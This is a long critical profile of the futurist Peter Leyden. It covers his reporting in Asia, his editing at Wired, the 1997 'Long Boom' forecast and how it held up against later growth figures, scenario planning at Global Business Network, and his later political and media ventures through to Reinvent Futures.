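# Peter Leyden: career from Wired and Global Business Network to Reinvent Futures

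## From newspaper reporter to managing editor of Wired

Peter Leyden is an American journalist and futurist who writes and speaks about how artificial intelligence, clean energy and bioengineering may change the world by 2050. He co-wrote "The Long Boom", the 1997 cover story in which the technology magazine Wired forecast 25 years of prosperity, and he now runs Reinvent Futures, a firm that advises executives on long-term change. Journalists consult him on how Silicon Valley sees AI. Brad Stone, the editor of Bloomberg Businessweek, opened a cover story with a speech Leyden gave to 300 entrepreneurs, investors and reporters in 2023. In September 2025, Wired quoted him on why some technology chiefs had come to support Donald Trump. Leyden includes both articles on his website under *Media Mentions of his Analysis & Insights*.

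Leyden's case for being read on AI rests mainly on his years at Wired in the 1990s. In his 2025 essay *A dozen reasons to read Peter Leyden at this critical juncture*, he says he watched the internet, a general-purpose technology, spread through the economy while East Coast pundits dismissed it, and he argues that AI will follow a similar curve with larger effects.

| Years | Work |
|---|---|
| Before about 1995 | Newspaper reporter in the Deep South, New England and the Midwest; correspondent in Seoul in the late 1980s |
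| About 1995 | Joins Wired in San Francisco |
| 1997–98 | Features editor, then managing editor; co-writes "The Long Boom" |
| After Wired | Global Business Network, a consulting firm on the future |
| 2005–08 | New Politics Institute, Washington |
| After 2008 | Founds Next Agenda, a web video company |
| 2012–20 | Founds and runs Reinvent, an online video company |
| Since the pandemic | Founds Reinvent Futures; hosts AI events in San Francisco in 2023 and 2024 |
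| 2025 | Starts *The Great Progression*, a series of essays on Substack |
| January 2027 | HarperCollins due to publish the book of the same name |

Much of this record relies on Leyden's own account, given in biographies meant to attract readers, clients and speaking engagements. Their agreement is weak evidence because he is the source of all of them. He also sometimes rounds dates in his own favour. For instance, he places "The Long Boom" in the mid-1990s, but it came out in July 1997, when the internet boom was already well under way.

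### Birmingham, Seoul and Lhasa

Leyden grew up in the Twin Cities of Minnesota, the eldest of four children in a middle-class Catholic family. At Georgetown University in Washington he designed his own major in intellectual history, covering the main Western thinkers since the Enlightenment, and graduated summa cum laude. Columbia University in New York gave him a full scholarship for a doctorate, but he left with a master's in comparative politics because, he says, he did not want to specialise. He then took a second master's at Columbia's journalism school.

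Leyden writes in *Personal & Chronological Long Bio* that he goes broad rather than deep, and that he thinks his value lies in connecting fields whose experts seldom talk to each other. That is a fair description of his later work, which combines AI, energy, biology and American politics into one story. A specialist in any one of these subjects will usually know more about it than he does.

Leyden worked on an oil rig off Louisiana. His first job in journalism was as a general assignment reporter in Birmingham, Alabama, where he spent a couple of years interviewing people across the state. He also worked for newspapers in New England and the Midwest, according to Reinvent Futures' *Founder Peter Leyden*. He travelled a great deal as well, hitchhiking from London to Cape Town and from Central America to Chicago, according to *About Peter Leyden* on his website.

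In the late 1980s Leyden moved to Seoul and reported on Asia, mostly for Newsweek. He was a special correspondent, a contractor rather than a staff member, and also sold stories to American newspapers. His best-known reporting trip came after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Newsweek had its staff correspondents in Beijing and the other big cities, so about a month later Leyden took a steam train from Hong Kong to Chengdu, a four-day trip, and went on to Tibet, which was under martial law and closed to journalists.

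In his October 2025 essay *The China Factor in The Great Progression of the Next 25 Years*, Leyden describes his arrest in Lhasa. He was photographing soldiers as they broke up a protest outside the Dalai Lama's summer palace and seized the Buddhist nuns leading it. In the confusion he swapped the film in his camera for a blank roll and slipped the used one to his girlfriend, now his wife, who hid it in her clothes. The soldiers then arrested him. At the jail he opened the camera and exposed the decoy roll, which angered the police. They confiscated the rest of his film, which they would have to send to Chengdu for developing. They released him before any results could come back, and the couple crossed overland into Nepal. The essay includes one of the photographs.

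Each step of the escape depended on something the Chinese state could not yet do. Nobody could look up his name when he applied for a visa, Lhasa had no laboratory to develop the film, and the border post had no telephone. When Leyden went back in September 2025, all of this had changed. The train to Chengdu took eight hours. Staff scanned his passport whenever he entered or left a train, and at hotels and museums. Chinese citizens had to scan their identity cards in the same places. A 42-year-old woman in Shanghai told him that cameras had ended pickpocketing. She also said that WeChat, the country's main messaging app, had locked her out for three months over mild complaints about the government during the pandemic.

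Leyden's view of the two journeys is mixed. He admires the growth he saw, above all in clean energy. In 2024 China installed 277 gigawatts of solar capacity, half of the world's total for the year, and built 70 per cent of the world's electric cars. But he also expects AI to strengthen surveillance and keep the Communist Party in power for the next 25 years. He therefore wants democracies to develop AI, and he advises the United States to leave leadership in clean technology to China and focus on AI.

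The essay's personal observations are good, but its forecasting is weaker. Leyden expects that China will not lead the world in AI, because he thinks top-down control and a lack of freedom stifle invention. He bases this on seeing no scrappy start-ups in the AI districts of Shanghai and Beijing, though he admits that he speaks no Mandarin and may have misread the signs. Yet the same essay describes about a hundred Chinese electric-car companies competing under the same government. He also wrongly says that China has no oil or gas of its own. It produces a good deal of both but imports most of its oil, so his explanation of why Beijing favours electric cars more or less holds.

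### Wired and its view of technology

After Asia, Leyden turned to the rise of the internet as the next big story. He recalled in an interview with the podcaster Socrates, in *The Great Progression* (2026), that he was in Minneapolis when a two-line email from Kevin Kelly, Wired's executive editor, brought him to San Francisco. In 2025 he said he had been in the Bay Area for thirty years, which puts the move at about 1995. Wired had first appeared in January 1993. His biographies accurately describe him as coming to work with the founders of Wired, but he was not a founder himself.

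Wired's founders, Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe, had published a small computer magazine in Amsterdam called Electric Word. In Edge's *Digerati* (1996), a book of profiles of internet figures, Kelly described Wired as a magazine about the culture of technology: the people behind it, the devices and the future they were making. The magazine reached a circulation of 300,000 in two and a half years. Its readers were 85 per cent male, about the same share as among internet users in 1993.

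Kelly called Wired a very optimistic magazine whose message was that "the future is friendly". This outlook is techno-optimism, the view that new technology tends to improve human life and that its harms can be managed. Kelly held a careful version of it. He expected many of the new possibilities created by the internet to be harmful, but he considered the increase in choice a gain on balance. He argued that each new medium adds to what people can do without taking the older ones away. Someone with a bent for art can now paint, make films or record music, while a person two centuries ago had fewer options.

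The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had asked how the optimists would ever find out that they were wrong. Kelly answered that they would find out too late, about ten years later, when they discovered they had fewer options than before. His answer is honest, but the test it sets is lenient. A society can have more options every year while many of its members grow poorer or lose work they valued, and the optimists would still be right by Kelly's measure.

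Rossetto's version was harder and more political. In *On WIRED magazine's startup phase*, Karpf, who read the entire back catalogue for a book about the digital future, traces it to the libertarianism Rossetto had taken up as a student. Rossetto thought that digital technology and free markets together would liberate people everywhere, and that governments and the established press would become irrelevant. Under him the magazine opposed regulation and treated entrepreneurs and investors as heroes. Leyden seems to have kept the optimism but dropped most of the politics, since he later spent four years helping Democrats use the internet.

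Money may also have influenced the magazine's tone. Wired sold many advertisements but never made a profit, because Rossetto spent the revenue on ventures such as the website HotWired. In 1996 he tried twice to sell shares to the public and failed both times. By 1998 Condé Nast had taken over the magazine, and the founders were out. Karpf conjectures that a company valued for seeming to see further than everyone else had a reason to make ever bolder predictions. He counts "The Long Boom" among its biggest misses. A former Wired editor replied under the article that critics had always exaggerated the optimism, and that the staff thought the technology would change everything but did not claim to know where it would lead. Leyden, however, writes that the staff "were all about figuring out the positive future that could come out of it", which is much closer to Karpf's account than to the former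 editor's.

### What he did there

Wired (1997) listed Leyden as one of three features editors in its June 1997 issue, a month before "The Long Boom" appeared, with Russ Mitchell as managing editor. Dunn (2022), in the New Statesman article *The end of the Long Boom*, is therefore right to call him features editor at the time. He had Mitchell's job by 28 February 1998, when a hostile reader who signed as valis (1998) sent a mailing list *What hath Wired wrought?*, which included the text of a Wired advertisement for reprints of the story. The advertisement named Leyden as managing editor. He was promoted between those two dates, after he had written the article that made his name.

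According to his website, Peter Leyden started at Wired as senior editor and later became managing editor. The June 1997 masthead lists no senior editors, so he may have held that title earlier or be using it loosely for features editor. He also describes the managing editor's job as running the magazine. The same masthead lists the managing editor below Kelly and the deputy editor, John Battelle, and managing editors usually handle schedules, staff and copy. He probably ran the magazine day to day but did not set its editorial direction.

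The masthead also shows how closely connected this circle was. Its contributing writers include Peter Schwartz, Leyden's co-author, and Stewart Brand, both of Global Business Network, where Leyden went next. The firm was an investor in Wired, and Karpf points out that the magazine ran an admiring feature on it in 1994 without telling readers so. *Peter Leyden*, a profile by the Long Now Foundation, which is devoted to very long-term thinking, names Brand as the foundation's co-founder, Kelly as its board co-chair and Schwartz as a board member. Leyden has hosted the foundation's conversations. Some of the remarkable innovators whose views he reports have been his friends and colleagues since the 1990s.

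Wired changed how Leyden saw his job. He had been, in his own words, "a neutral observer watching what's happening", and he became an entrepreneur who makes things happen. His subject also changed, from the present to the next few decades. He says Wired's staff were helping to create the new world as well as chronicling it, and he plainly means this as praise.

A reporter would hear it as a warning. Someone who covers a technology and hopes it succeeds will tend to collect evidence that it can, and Leyden has been open about wanting it to succeed. He can still be right, and he still has a reporter's eye for detail, but his preference affects what readers can rely on him for. He organises his work around four questions: what is going on today, what is probably coming, what is possible, and what people should do about it. His description of a world that AI has made richer and cleaner by 2050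 mostly answers the third, but he writes so confidently that it is easy to mistake for a prediction. Readers will also need other writers to judge how likely that world is and to get a full account of who would lose on the way there.

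## The Long Boom and scenario planning at Global Business Network

Leyden says he learned the futures business at Global Business Network (GBN), a consulting firm that helped companies and governments plan for the long term. He had already written the 1997 article "The Long Boom" with Peter Schwartz, one of GBN's founders, while still at Wired. He left Wired in 1998 to work full time on the book version and joined GBN later, according to Reinvent Futures' *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More*. Any professional futures experience behind the article therefore came mainly from Schwartz, who had headed scenario planning at Royal Dutch/Shell from 1982 to 1986 and whose 1991 book *The Art of the Long View* is still a standard text.

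### How scenario planning works

Scenario planning means writing several different scenarios, usually three or four, and testing decisions against each. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, used to prepare for that future without claiming it is the most likely. A forecast, by contrast, is a claim about what will happen, and events can show that it was wrong. *What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004), a guide GBN published for charities, divides scenario planning into five phases.

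Planners start by settling on a question. They interview the people who will make the decision and some outsiders, choose a period (usually five to ten years), and write the question down. In the late 1990s the College of Marin, a community college in northern California, asked whether it should shrink over the next ten years in order to get stronger.

They then list the outside forces that could affect the answer. Some, such as the ageing of a population, are fairly certain and belong in every story. Others, such as public opinion, are hard to predict. A food bank, for example, would think of food supply first, but it should also consider the labour market.

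In the third phase they rank these forces by importance and uncertainty and keep the two that rank highest on both. Each becomes a line between two extremes, and crossing the lines gives four boxes, one for each scenario. The guide's example crosses the size of government with the strength of the economy. Big government and a strong economy might bring a good safety net and a narrower income gap. Small government and a weak economy might leave social services crumbling, or lead local people to create their own. Scearce and Fulton warn against writing just a best, a worst and a most likely case, presumably because everyone would plan for the likely one.

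Next, the planners imagine working in each of the four worlds and ask what they would do today to prepare. Steps that make sense in all four carry little risk, unlike steps that would help in only one. Finally, they choose a few early signs, such as the passage of a disputed law, that would indicate which story is starting to come true. According to the guide, organisations sometimes skip this phase when they are short of time. This is unfortunate because it is the phase most likely to show them that they were wrong.

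Sudden events need to be planned for separately. In the early 1990s a teaching hospital in Oregon rehearsed an eruption of Mount Hood, a volcano that had been quiet since the mid-1800s. The hospital made a contingency plan for an eruption but did not base its strategy on one.

The best-known example comes from South Africa, where politicians, activists, trade unionists and business leaders wrote four stories in 1991 about the end of apartheid. In Ostrich, talks broke down. In Lame Duck, a long transition left the government too weak to satisfy anyone. In Icarus, the African National Congress won power and overspent until the economy crashed. In Flight of the Flamingos, all sides rose slowly together. The group shared the stories widely, giving South Africans common terms for debating the transition.

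There is less evidence that the method improves decisions. GBN's usual example of success is Shell, where the planner Pierre Wack and his team used scenarios in the 1970s. The guide credits them with helping Shell anticipate the Arab oil embargo and later prepare for the fall in oil prices in the 1980s. But GBN sold scenario planning, and one company's successes cannot show how often it works. Scearce and Fulton also say that a good set of scenarios need not portray the future accurately, so long as it helps an organisation to learn, adapt and act. That is a sensible standard for a planning tool, but it means that a scenario does not succeed just because it comes true.

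### The firm and its network

Schwartz set up GBN in Berkeley in 1987 with Stewart Brand, Jay Ogilvy, Napier Collyns and Lawrence Wilkinson. Brand had already founded the Whole Earth Catalog, the Hackers Conference and The WELL, an early online community, according to the Computer History Museum's *Stewart Brand*.

By 1998 GBN had nearly 100 clients, including IBM, AT&T, the government of Singapore and the National Education Association, an American teachers' union. Members paid $35,000 a year, and more for custom scenarios. In return they got workshops, training, a private website and a book club run by Brand. They also met the firm's network of more than a hundred outside experts, including the musician Brian Eno, the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson and Kevin Kelly of Wired.

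Whole Earth Redux's *Access to Cool* describes one way GBN gathered material. The firm paid the $5,500 travel budget of a writer named Baker, who went to study the "global teenager". Baker published a report, and GBN could use the rest of the research to explain teenagers to its clients as an emerging market. The report's introduction acknowledged the arrangement.

Peter Leyden spent four years cultivating the network at Global Business Network, according to his website. Reinvent Futures' *Professional Bios Ready to Use* gives his title as Network Director. At the time he used the title "knowledge developer", which appears in a 2002 interview and in his publisher's description of him. He may have held both titles.

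Leyden names Schwartz and Brand as mentors. In Reinvent Futures' *Advising Senior Leaders on Strategic Foresight*, he credits Schwartz with teaching him the tools of the trade. In his own *Leyden's Network of Remarkable Innovators*, he says he learned from Brand how to find unusual innovators and build them into networks. Brand's lesson seems to have lasted better. Leyden has gathered experts for most of his career since, but his best-known stories about the future each describe a single outcome, without the alternatives that Schwartz's method calls for.

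His main publication from those years was *What's Next?*, written with GBN's president, Eamonn Kelly, and due out in September 2002. The two talked to 50 people about subjects ranging from China's role in the world to biotechnology. According to Publishers Weekly, the book's main conclusion was that successful business leaders would need an "adaptive advantage", the ability to read the culture as well as the market. This is vaguer than anything in "The Long Boom" but closer to the spirit of scenario planning, because a firm that can adapt does not need to know which future is coming.

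The consulting company Monitor Group bought GBN in 2000 and soon ended the membership scheme. Schwartz left for the software company Salesforce in 2011. Deloitte took over Monitor in January 2013, and GBN ceased to exist. One of GBN's late projects shows how easily readers confuse scenarios with forecasts. In 2010 GBN and the Rockefeller Foundation published four scenarios about technology and poor countries, one of which included a pandemic. Ten years later people shared the document as proof that somebody had planned the coronavirus.

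### A history of the future

Schwartz and Leyden subtitled their article "A History of the Future, 1980–2020" and told much of it as if they already knew how the period would turn out. In outline, they argued that with the Cold War over, country after country would deregulate, privatise, cut its deficit and open itself to foreign investment. Computers, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology would raise productivity, and clean energy would spread because it was profitable. Growth would reach the poorest countries, and people who felt richer would become more generous. In a passage reproduced on the trading blog Slope of Hope, they wrote that growth could eventually "double the world's economy every dozen years".

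Telling the story as history makes it vivid, but it also hides the places where events could go another way. The authors put their doubts in a sidebar, which Kottke, in *Revisiting the Long Boom*, reprints in full. It calls the boom "one possible future" and lists ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut it short:

1. A new cold war between the United States and China
2. New technologies that fail to raise productivity
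3. A Russia run by a mafia, or one whose nationalism threatens Europe
4. A breakdown of European integration
5. Climate change that disrupts the food supply
6. A rise in crime and terrorism
7. A surge in cancer caused by pollution
8. Soaring energy prices
9. A plague that kills upward of 200 million people
10. A social and cultural backlash against progress

In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf points out that the 11,000-word article hardly mentions these dangers again. It does not say how likely they were or how anyone might avoid them. He calls this kind of scenario a prediction with plausible deniability. A futures practitioner made a similar criticism in an essay that appeared on The Good Men Project. He argued that a proper set of scenarios would have included some of these dangers in the other scenarios, and that the article, with only one story, was a forecast.

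*Peter Schwartz offers two scenarios for the future* (Pine, 1995) reported on a speech in which Schwartz gave a business audience a hopeful and a pessimistic version of the year 2000. In 1997, he and Leyden deliberately published only a hopeful scenario. They wanted to spread what they called "a radically optimistic meme" because they believed a good story would encourage people through difficult times.

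For the 1999 book they added a third author, Joel Hyatt, the founder of a chain of legal offices, and interviewed hundreds of experts. The book gave more space than the article to hydrogen fuel cells and to biotechnology, which they expected to drive the second half of the boom. It also considered a war over oil and gas around the Caspian Sea. Its economic claim was more exact than the article's: sustainable growth of between 4 and 6 per cent a year, with rising wages, low unemployment and no inflation. The reviewer at Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, wrote first that the authors "predict" twenty more years of growth, and later that theirs was "not a book of predictions".

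### Testing the growth rate

An economy that doubles in twelve years grows by about 5.9 per cent a year. According to World Bank figures, the world economy grew by about 2.8 per cent a year in real terms from 1997 to 2020. At that rate, it would take about 25 years to double.

| | Growth a year | Years to double | Size in 2020 (1997 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 5.9% | 12 | 3.8 |
| Book, low end | 4% | 18 | 2.5 |
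| Book, high end | 6% | 12 | 3.8 |
| World Bank record | about 2.8% | about 25 | 1.9 |

By 2020, the world economy was about half the size it would have been at the article's growth rate. The pandemic explains little of the gap, since ending the calculation in 2019 raises average growth only to about 3.1 per cent. Adjusting for local prices, which gives poor countries more weight, raises it to roughly 3.5 per cent, a rate at which the economy would still take 20 years to double.

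"The Long Boom" did say "could eventually", so the fast growth could be read as due later in the story. But the world economy did not grow by 5.9 per cent in any year of the period. The figure was not absurd, since growth had averaged about 5 per cent in the 1960s. The bigger problem for the forecast is that growth did not speed up after the article appeared. The world economy grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1980 to 1997 and at much the same rate afterwards, which was still good for a great many people.

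### Leyden's own scoring

Leyden reviewed the article's record in 2022, in the essay that introduced The Great Progression, which Karpf quotes. Leyden wrote that the broad story had "pretty much played out by 2020". He noted that internet users had gone from 25 million to 4 billion. China's economy had grown from less than $1 trillion in 1995 to $15 trillion, and 800 million Chinese peasants had escaped extreme poverty. The Dow Jones index had risen from 5,000 to 30,000, and Apple, close to bankruptcy when the article came out, had become the first trillion-dollar company. He admitted two misses: progress on climate change had been slower, and no one had landed on Mars. He added that all ten spoilers had appeared in some form but had not stopped the broad story.

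The article deserves credit for the internet figure, because the spread of networks was central to it. It was only partly right about China. China's growth was enormous and owed a lot to open trade, but Schwartz and Leyden had also expected growth to make the country more democratic. Chinese poverty had also been falling since around 1980, so a good part of the decline happened before they wrote.

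The Dow is the weakest item. Leyden counts a sixfold rise from 1995, but the index was already close to 8,000 in July 1997, and the rise since then is only fourfold. A share index also measures what investors will pay for companies, which can rise without any boom in output. Dunn attributes the long bull market after 2009 to central banks, which made borrowing very cheap and created more than $10 trillion, while British productivity growth fell and real wages stagnated. Leyden himself had rejected this measure in 2002, when shares were down, saying that the stock market was "simply a symptom" of the real boom.

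Leyden's omissions matter more. On its cover, Wired had promised prosperity, freedom and a better environment. Leyden conceded that part of the environmental promise had not been met, but he did not assess freedom. He also omitted the growth rate from his evidence for prosperity, though it is the only number in the Wired article that anyone can check.

He and his critics also treat the spoilers too generously. Kottke counts seven of the ten as having happened, but fewer did if they are read as written. Covid-19 killed perhaps a tenth of the 200 million people in the sidebar, and no wave of cancer from pollution overwhelmed the hospitals. Britain left the European Union, but eight formerly communist countries had joined it in 2004. The loose count lets critics joke about the forecast and lets Leyden present the boom as unstoppable. Yet the spoilers were supposed to end the boom. If all ten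 happened and the boom continued, "The Long Boom" had named nothing that would have counted against its story. Its list did not include the banking crisis of 2008, the worst economic shock between 1997 and the pandemic.

### The critics and the replies

In August 1998, Rushkoff (1998) called the Long Boom a pyramid scheme to draw investors into technology shares. In *Why Futurists Suck*, he also said that futurists described a future that kept them in business. He offered no evidence about Schwartz's or Leyden's motives, but he did say that shares were far too expensive, and the market began to fall in March 2000.

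Leyden gave his first long defence two years after that, in Salon's *"The Long Boom" is back!* (2002). He argued that one mild recession proved little, because the boom after the Second World War had included six. He added that new technologies such as railways had set off share bubbles and then changed the economy after the crash. Both points are sound, and the internet later did what he expected. He also admitted to hubris in the talk of an old economy that "didn't get it", which he called "really ridiculous". But he still believed in a cure for cancer, and he reported that people now expected replacement organs grown from stem cells within ten years. Neither the cure nor the organs had arrived by 2012.

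The 2022 reply was less searching, listing events that came late or never happened without examining why. Karpf objects that a forecaster who adjusts old predictions until they look right will learn nothing from them. He thinks "The Long Boom" started with optimism and then chose trends to fit, and that it assumed open markets would work everywhere, the gains would be widely shared, and the new technology would seldom be used for harm.

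Dunn's review suggests that "The Long Boom" was better at predicting technology than politics. It predicted that videophones would catch on around 2005, and Skype added video calls at the end of that year. It also predicted that Intel would build a chip with a billion transistors around 2010, which Intel did five years early. But it wrongly predicted a settled Russia, a Britain inside the euro and an America that welcomed immigrants.

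The critics also overreach in places. Karpf's examples of passages that now read badly include one in which a strong economy solves America's deficit problem by about 2000. The federal budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, though the surplus did not last. Both men also say little about the world's poor, a subject on which the optimists were closer to the truth than many of the people who laughed at them. The share of people living on less than $2.15 a day fell from nearly a third in the late 1990s to about a tenth in 2019, mostly because of Asia.

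### Whether a possibility can come true

Leyden describes *The Long Boom* in two ways. Reinvent Futures says the article "was not a flat out prediction" and was meant partly to inspire people who build things. His website says the book "foretold" how the digital economy would change the world, and that those changes largely happened. He can defend either description, but it would be inconsistent to take credit for the accurate forecasts while excusing the wrong ones as never meant to be predictions.

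Judged as a forecast, "The Long Boom" was right about the internet and China's growth but wrong about politics and the rate of economic growth. The credit for its correct predictions depends on what other people expected. Many people in Silicon Valley in 1997 thought the internet would spread, so predicting that deserves less credit than making a claim about a chip with a specific date.

If *The Long Boom* was a scenario, its accuracy matters little. Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* quotes Schwartz, who still believes in the long boom, saying that a futurist can hardly get everything right. He says the purpose is to test a decision against several scenarios so that it does not go wrong in the ones that occur. A single optimistic scenario cannot provide that test. An investor who read the book and bought a Nasdaq index fund at the peak in March 2000 would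 have lost more than three-quarters of the money by October 2002, and the index took 15 years to recover. A second scenario, in which the technology succeeded but the shares collapsed, would have helped that investor more than the first one coming true.

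## From the New Politics Institute to Reinvent Futures

Leyden brought his working method from Global Business Network. He gathers experts from different fields, puts a question to them and publishes what they say, much as Stewart Brand had gathered outsiders for the firm's clients. Since 2005 he has done this in four organisations, with little change in the method. Democratic donors paid for the work at first, then investors and conference hosts, and later companies that wanted to be better known in Silicon Valley.

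### The New Politics Institute

The New Politics Institute opened in Washington on 10 May 2005, six months after George W. Bush won a second term. It was part of the New Democrat Network (NDN), a group that backed centrist Democrats. It aimed to help progressives win elections with new media and technology, and left policy to others. SourceWatch's *New Politics Institute* puts the planned budget at $1.5 million to $2 million. Andy and Deborah Rappaport, two Bay Area philanthropists, were to provide most of the money, with the Service Employees International Union as a major partner.

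Leyden calls himself a cofounder of the New Politics Institute, but the records from 2005 do not support this. On launch day, ABC News' *The Note* named the founders as Simon Rosenberg, who ran NDN, the blogger Markos Moulitsas and the Rappaports. About a week later, the institute's website listed a founding team of eleven people that did not include Leyden, and SourceWatch copied the list. The director was Theo Yedinsky, who had just managed Rosenberg's campaign to chair the Democratic National Committee.

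Leyden seems to have taken over within months. The community organiser Wade Rathke, who met him for coffee in New Orleans in the summer of 2008, wrote in Chief Organizer's *Next Agenda* (2008) that Rosenberg had founded the institute and Leyden had directed it for the past three years. Leyden was its second director, though he may feel that he built it, since he ran it for most of its early life. His "four-year cycle" in politics lasted closer to three years.

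The institute's main product was the New Tools Campaign. In 2006 it urged progressives to adopt cable advertising, blogs, Spanish-language media and search advertising. A year later it added web video, mobile phones, social networks and microtargeting (using databases to decide which voters get which message). People who worked with each tool wrote a practical memo on it. The video memo, according to NDN's *Political Technology*, described five sets of equipment, from a $25 package for volunteers to one for Senate campaigns at about $10,000.

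Leyden presented the tools at free lunches in Washington. NDN's *An NPI DC Event on The Powerful New Political Tools of 2006* (2006) outlines a format of half a dozen short talks followed by an audience discussion. The speakers that day included a regional director from Google and the producer of a popular video in which Will Ferrell played Bush. Nancy Pelosi's director of new media spoke at a session in May 2007, which C-Span broadcast, and Facebook's chief privacy officer was on the programme that November.

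Leyden says in his biographies that he took top technologists from Silicon Valley to Washington every month. The institute announced public events in May, June and July 2007, but most speakers were strategists, campaigners, writers and media producers. Leyden also mentions private sessions, which the technologists may have attended.

Several of the experts were selling what they recommended. The founder of Blogads, which placed advertisements on blogs, wrote the memo on online advertising. The founders of Mobile Commons, a text-messaging company, wrote the memo on mobile phones, and the expert from Google explained why campaigns should buy search ads. Leyden named their companies, so nobody was deceived. The experts were probably right that most campaigns were behind, but suppliers are poor judges of how much a campaign should spend on their products.

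The institute credited its first four tools with helping progressives in the 2006 elections, but its announcements gave no figures. In April 2007, Leyden predicted in the New York Times Magazine that the need for money would reach "probably a pretty low ceiling, compared to past campaigns", in a passage that NDN reposted. Barack Obama then raised about $745 million for his 2008 campaign, roughly twice what Bush had raised in 2004, and became the first major-party nominee to refuse public funding for the general election.

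Leyden had evidence against his prediction within weeks. That June he posted Wall Street Journal figures on NDN's blog showing that presidential candidates had spent an estimated $1.7 million online in three months and collected about $22 million. When raising money becomes that cheap, candidates raise more. He correctly predicted that the internet would change campaign finance but got the direction wrong.

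He was more accurate about voters. A report the institute commissioned in 2007 found that Millennials, defined as people born from 1978 to 1996, leaned strongly towards progressive politics. The next year, voters under 30 backed Obama by about two to one. By 2024, however, the Democrats' lead among that generation had shrunk to single figures. Leyden also startled Rathke by saying that the 2008 election was virtually over and might be a landslide. Obama won by seven points and 365 electoral votes to 173.

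### Obama's advisory committee

Leyden says he served on Obama's Technology and Media Advisory Committee in 2008, but no independent record confirms it. Silva's *Obama tech policy team borrows from Clinton years* names about twenty people who led the campaign's work on technology policy, but not Leyden. The campaign's *Tech Leaders Announce Support for Barack Obama* (2007) lists about forty supporters and does not include him either.

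Neither list rules him out. Silva added that scores of other people from companies and universities backed Obama, and that some of them contributed to policy. An ordinary member of a large committee would not have made the news. The claim is plausible for someone who had spent three years on this subject, but it rests only on Leyden's word, and membership of such a group would be weak evidence of influence.

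There is no sign that he or the institute changed how Obama's campaign worked. The campaign did much of what the memos advised, and in August 2008 it announced Joe Biden as Obama's running mate by text message. But it had its own specialists, including Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, and Howard Dean's campaign had already shown in 2003 what the internet could do. The institute continued without Leyden. *NPI Event, Feb 17th* (Boscov-Ellen, 2009) advertised another lunch on new tools a month after Obama took office.

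### Next Agenda and Reinvent

Leyden described Next Agenda to Rathke as a planned progressive think tank that would design government programmes for the next 20 or 30 years. It became a video company with outside investors. Cameras, editing and storage were getting cheaper, and YouTube would distribute the videos for free, so a small team could film a conference for people who had not been invited.

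Peter Leyden's *Short Documentary-Style Videos of Leyden* describes several of these jobs. In Cambridge, England, Next Agenda covered the first conference of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which the financier George Soros helped set up. About 250 people attended, including half a dozen Nobel laureates in economics. Next Agenda also filmed an executive gathering outside Paris for the consulting firm Sogeti. It held its own summit in San Francisco in about 2010, where Leyden posed what he called the Clean Energy Challenge to some 250 people from the solar and electric-car industries.

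Leyden founded Reinvent in 2012 and chose its speakers and subjects himself, which he could not have done by filming conferences hosted by others. The early series ran under the name Reinventors. Instead of meeting in a hall, guests joined by Skype or Google Hangouts and talked for an hour or more, and anyone could watch the recording. Slow connections made the picture rough, but a discussion cost far less than a conference.

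*Lessig, Kos, and other internet leaders discuss how to change campaign finance* (Leubitz, 2013) lists the publisher Tim O'Reilly, the venture capitalist Brad Burnham and Change.org founder Ben Rattray among the guests at a July 2013 roundtable on campaign finance. Douglas Rushkoff invited Loomio, which makes software for group decisions, to another roundtable that November on whether networked protest movements could replace ordinary politics (Loomio, 2013). Leyden did not shut out his critics, since Rushkoff had called the Long Boom a pyramid scheme fifteen years earlier.

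But the same people kept coming back. Rattray had already spoken at one of the New Politics Institute's lunches. Anna Galland, who ran the campaign group MoveOn, was listed as a participant in both of the 2013 roundtables. In 2014 Leyden hosted a 90-minute session on how to win immigration reform, and UnidosUS's *Reinventing the Immigration Reform Strategy in 2014* names Simon Rosenberg and Luis Ubiñas, a former fellow of the institute, among the panellists. Everyone it names supported reform. That suits a meeting about strategy, but such a panel is badly placed to explain why reform kept failing in Congress, as it did again that year.

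Reinvent later returned to in-person events. Its project on the future of work, in partnership with Airbnb, opened with panels and group discussions in the Bay Area. Leyden told the guests that real innovation comes from clever people of different backgrounds talking at length, in remarks the economist DeLong (2017) shared in *Should-Read*. Four cameras filmed everyone, including the audience. Leyden complained that strategy consultants held such conversations behind closed doors, where "so much gets lost". Airbnb had a commercial interest in the subject, since its business depends on people earning money outside ordinary jobs. Leyden often cites the project but doesn't credit it with any particular finding.

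The company's most popular series was What's Now San Francisco. Each month for five years, Leyden interviewed a technologist, entrepreneur or thinker in front of an invited audience and streamed the conversation online. Capgemini, a French consulting group, paid for the series. According to Reinvent Futures, Capgemini had arrived in San Francisco in 2015 with little presence and wanted to join the technology scene. Joe Boggio, who ran its innovation lab in the city, provided the room and hosted the series with Leyden. The series made Capgemini better known and brought it new recruits and more sales.

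Leyden says the pandemic ended both the gatherings and Reinvent. Reinvent had specialised in group video for years, and demand for it surged in 2020, but the company probably no longer depended on video for its income. A sponsor was paying for monthly in-person gatherings, which had stopped. Zoom had also made group video so easy that few people would pay for help with it.

### The pandemic years

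Leyden went back to writing, speaking and interviewing. He hosted an online conversation series, the Civilization Salons, with the Long Now Foundation, whose founders and board included several of his old colleagues. He also began The Transformation, a history of the years 2020 to 2050 told as if from the future, and presented it at the foundation in February 2021 as a successor to "The Long Boom".

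He based The Transformation on long interviews with 25 experts. The Long Now Foundation describes it as an optimistic analysis of technologies and trends that are "largely positive" and might reinforce one another. Such interviews are good for learning what a field can already do and what its leaders hope to do next, but they are much weaker evidence that the overall scenario will happen. An expert on solar power can explain why panels will get cheaper but has no special knowledge of whether voters will accept the power lines. If Leyden picks mainly hopeful trends and interviews the people working on them, the overall picture will be hopeful however many experts he includes. The project led to his 2022 essay, *The Great Progression*.

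### Reinvent Futures as a business

Reinvent Futures is a separate firm from Reinvent, which was a media company with investors. Reinvent Futures sells Leyden's knowledge and contacts. Boggio, who had left Capgemini, joined as managing director to handle partnerships and finance.

The business has three sources of income, and the most regular is speaking. Leyden gives about one paid talk a month, mostly at business conferences, through the agency Keppler Speakers. He also advises executives and boards on long-term change, in projects that range from a workshop to several months of work. His clients have included Airbnb in its early days and the design software company Autodesk during the pandemic.

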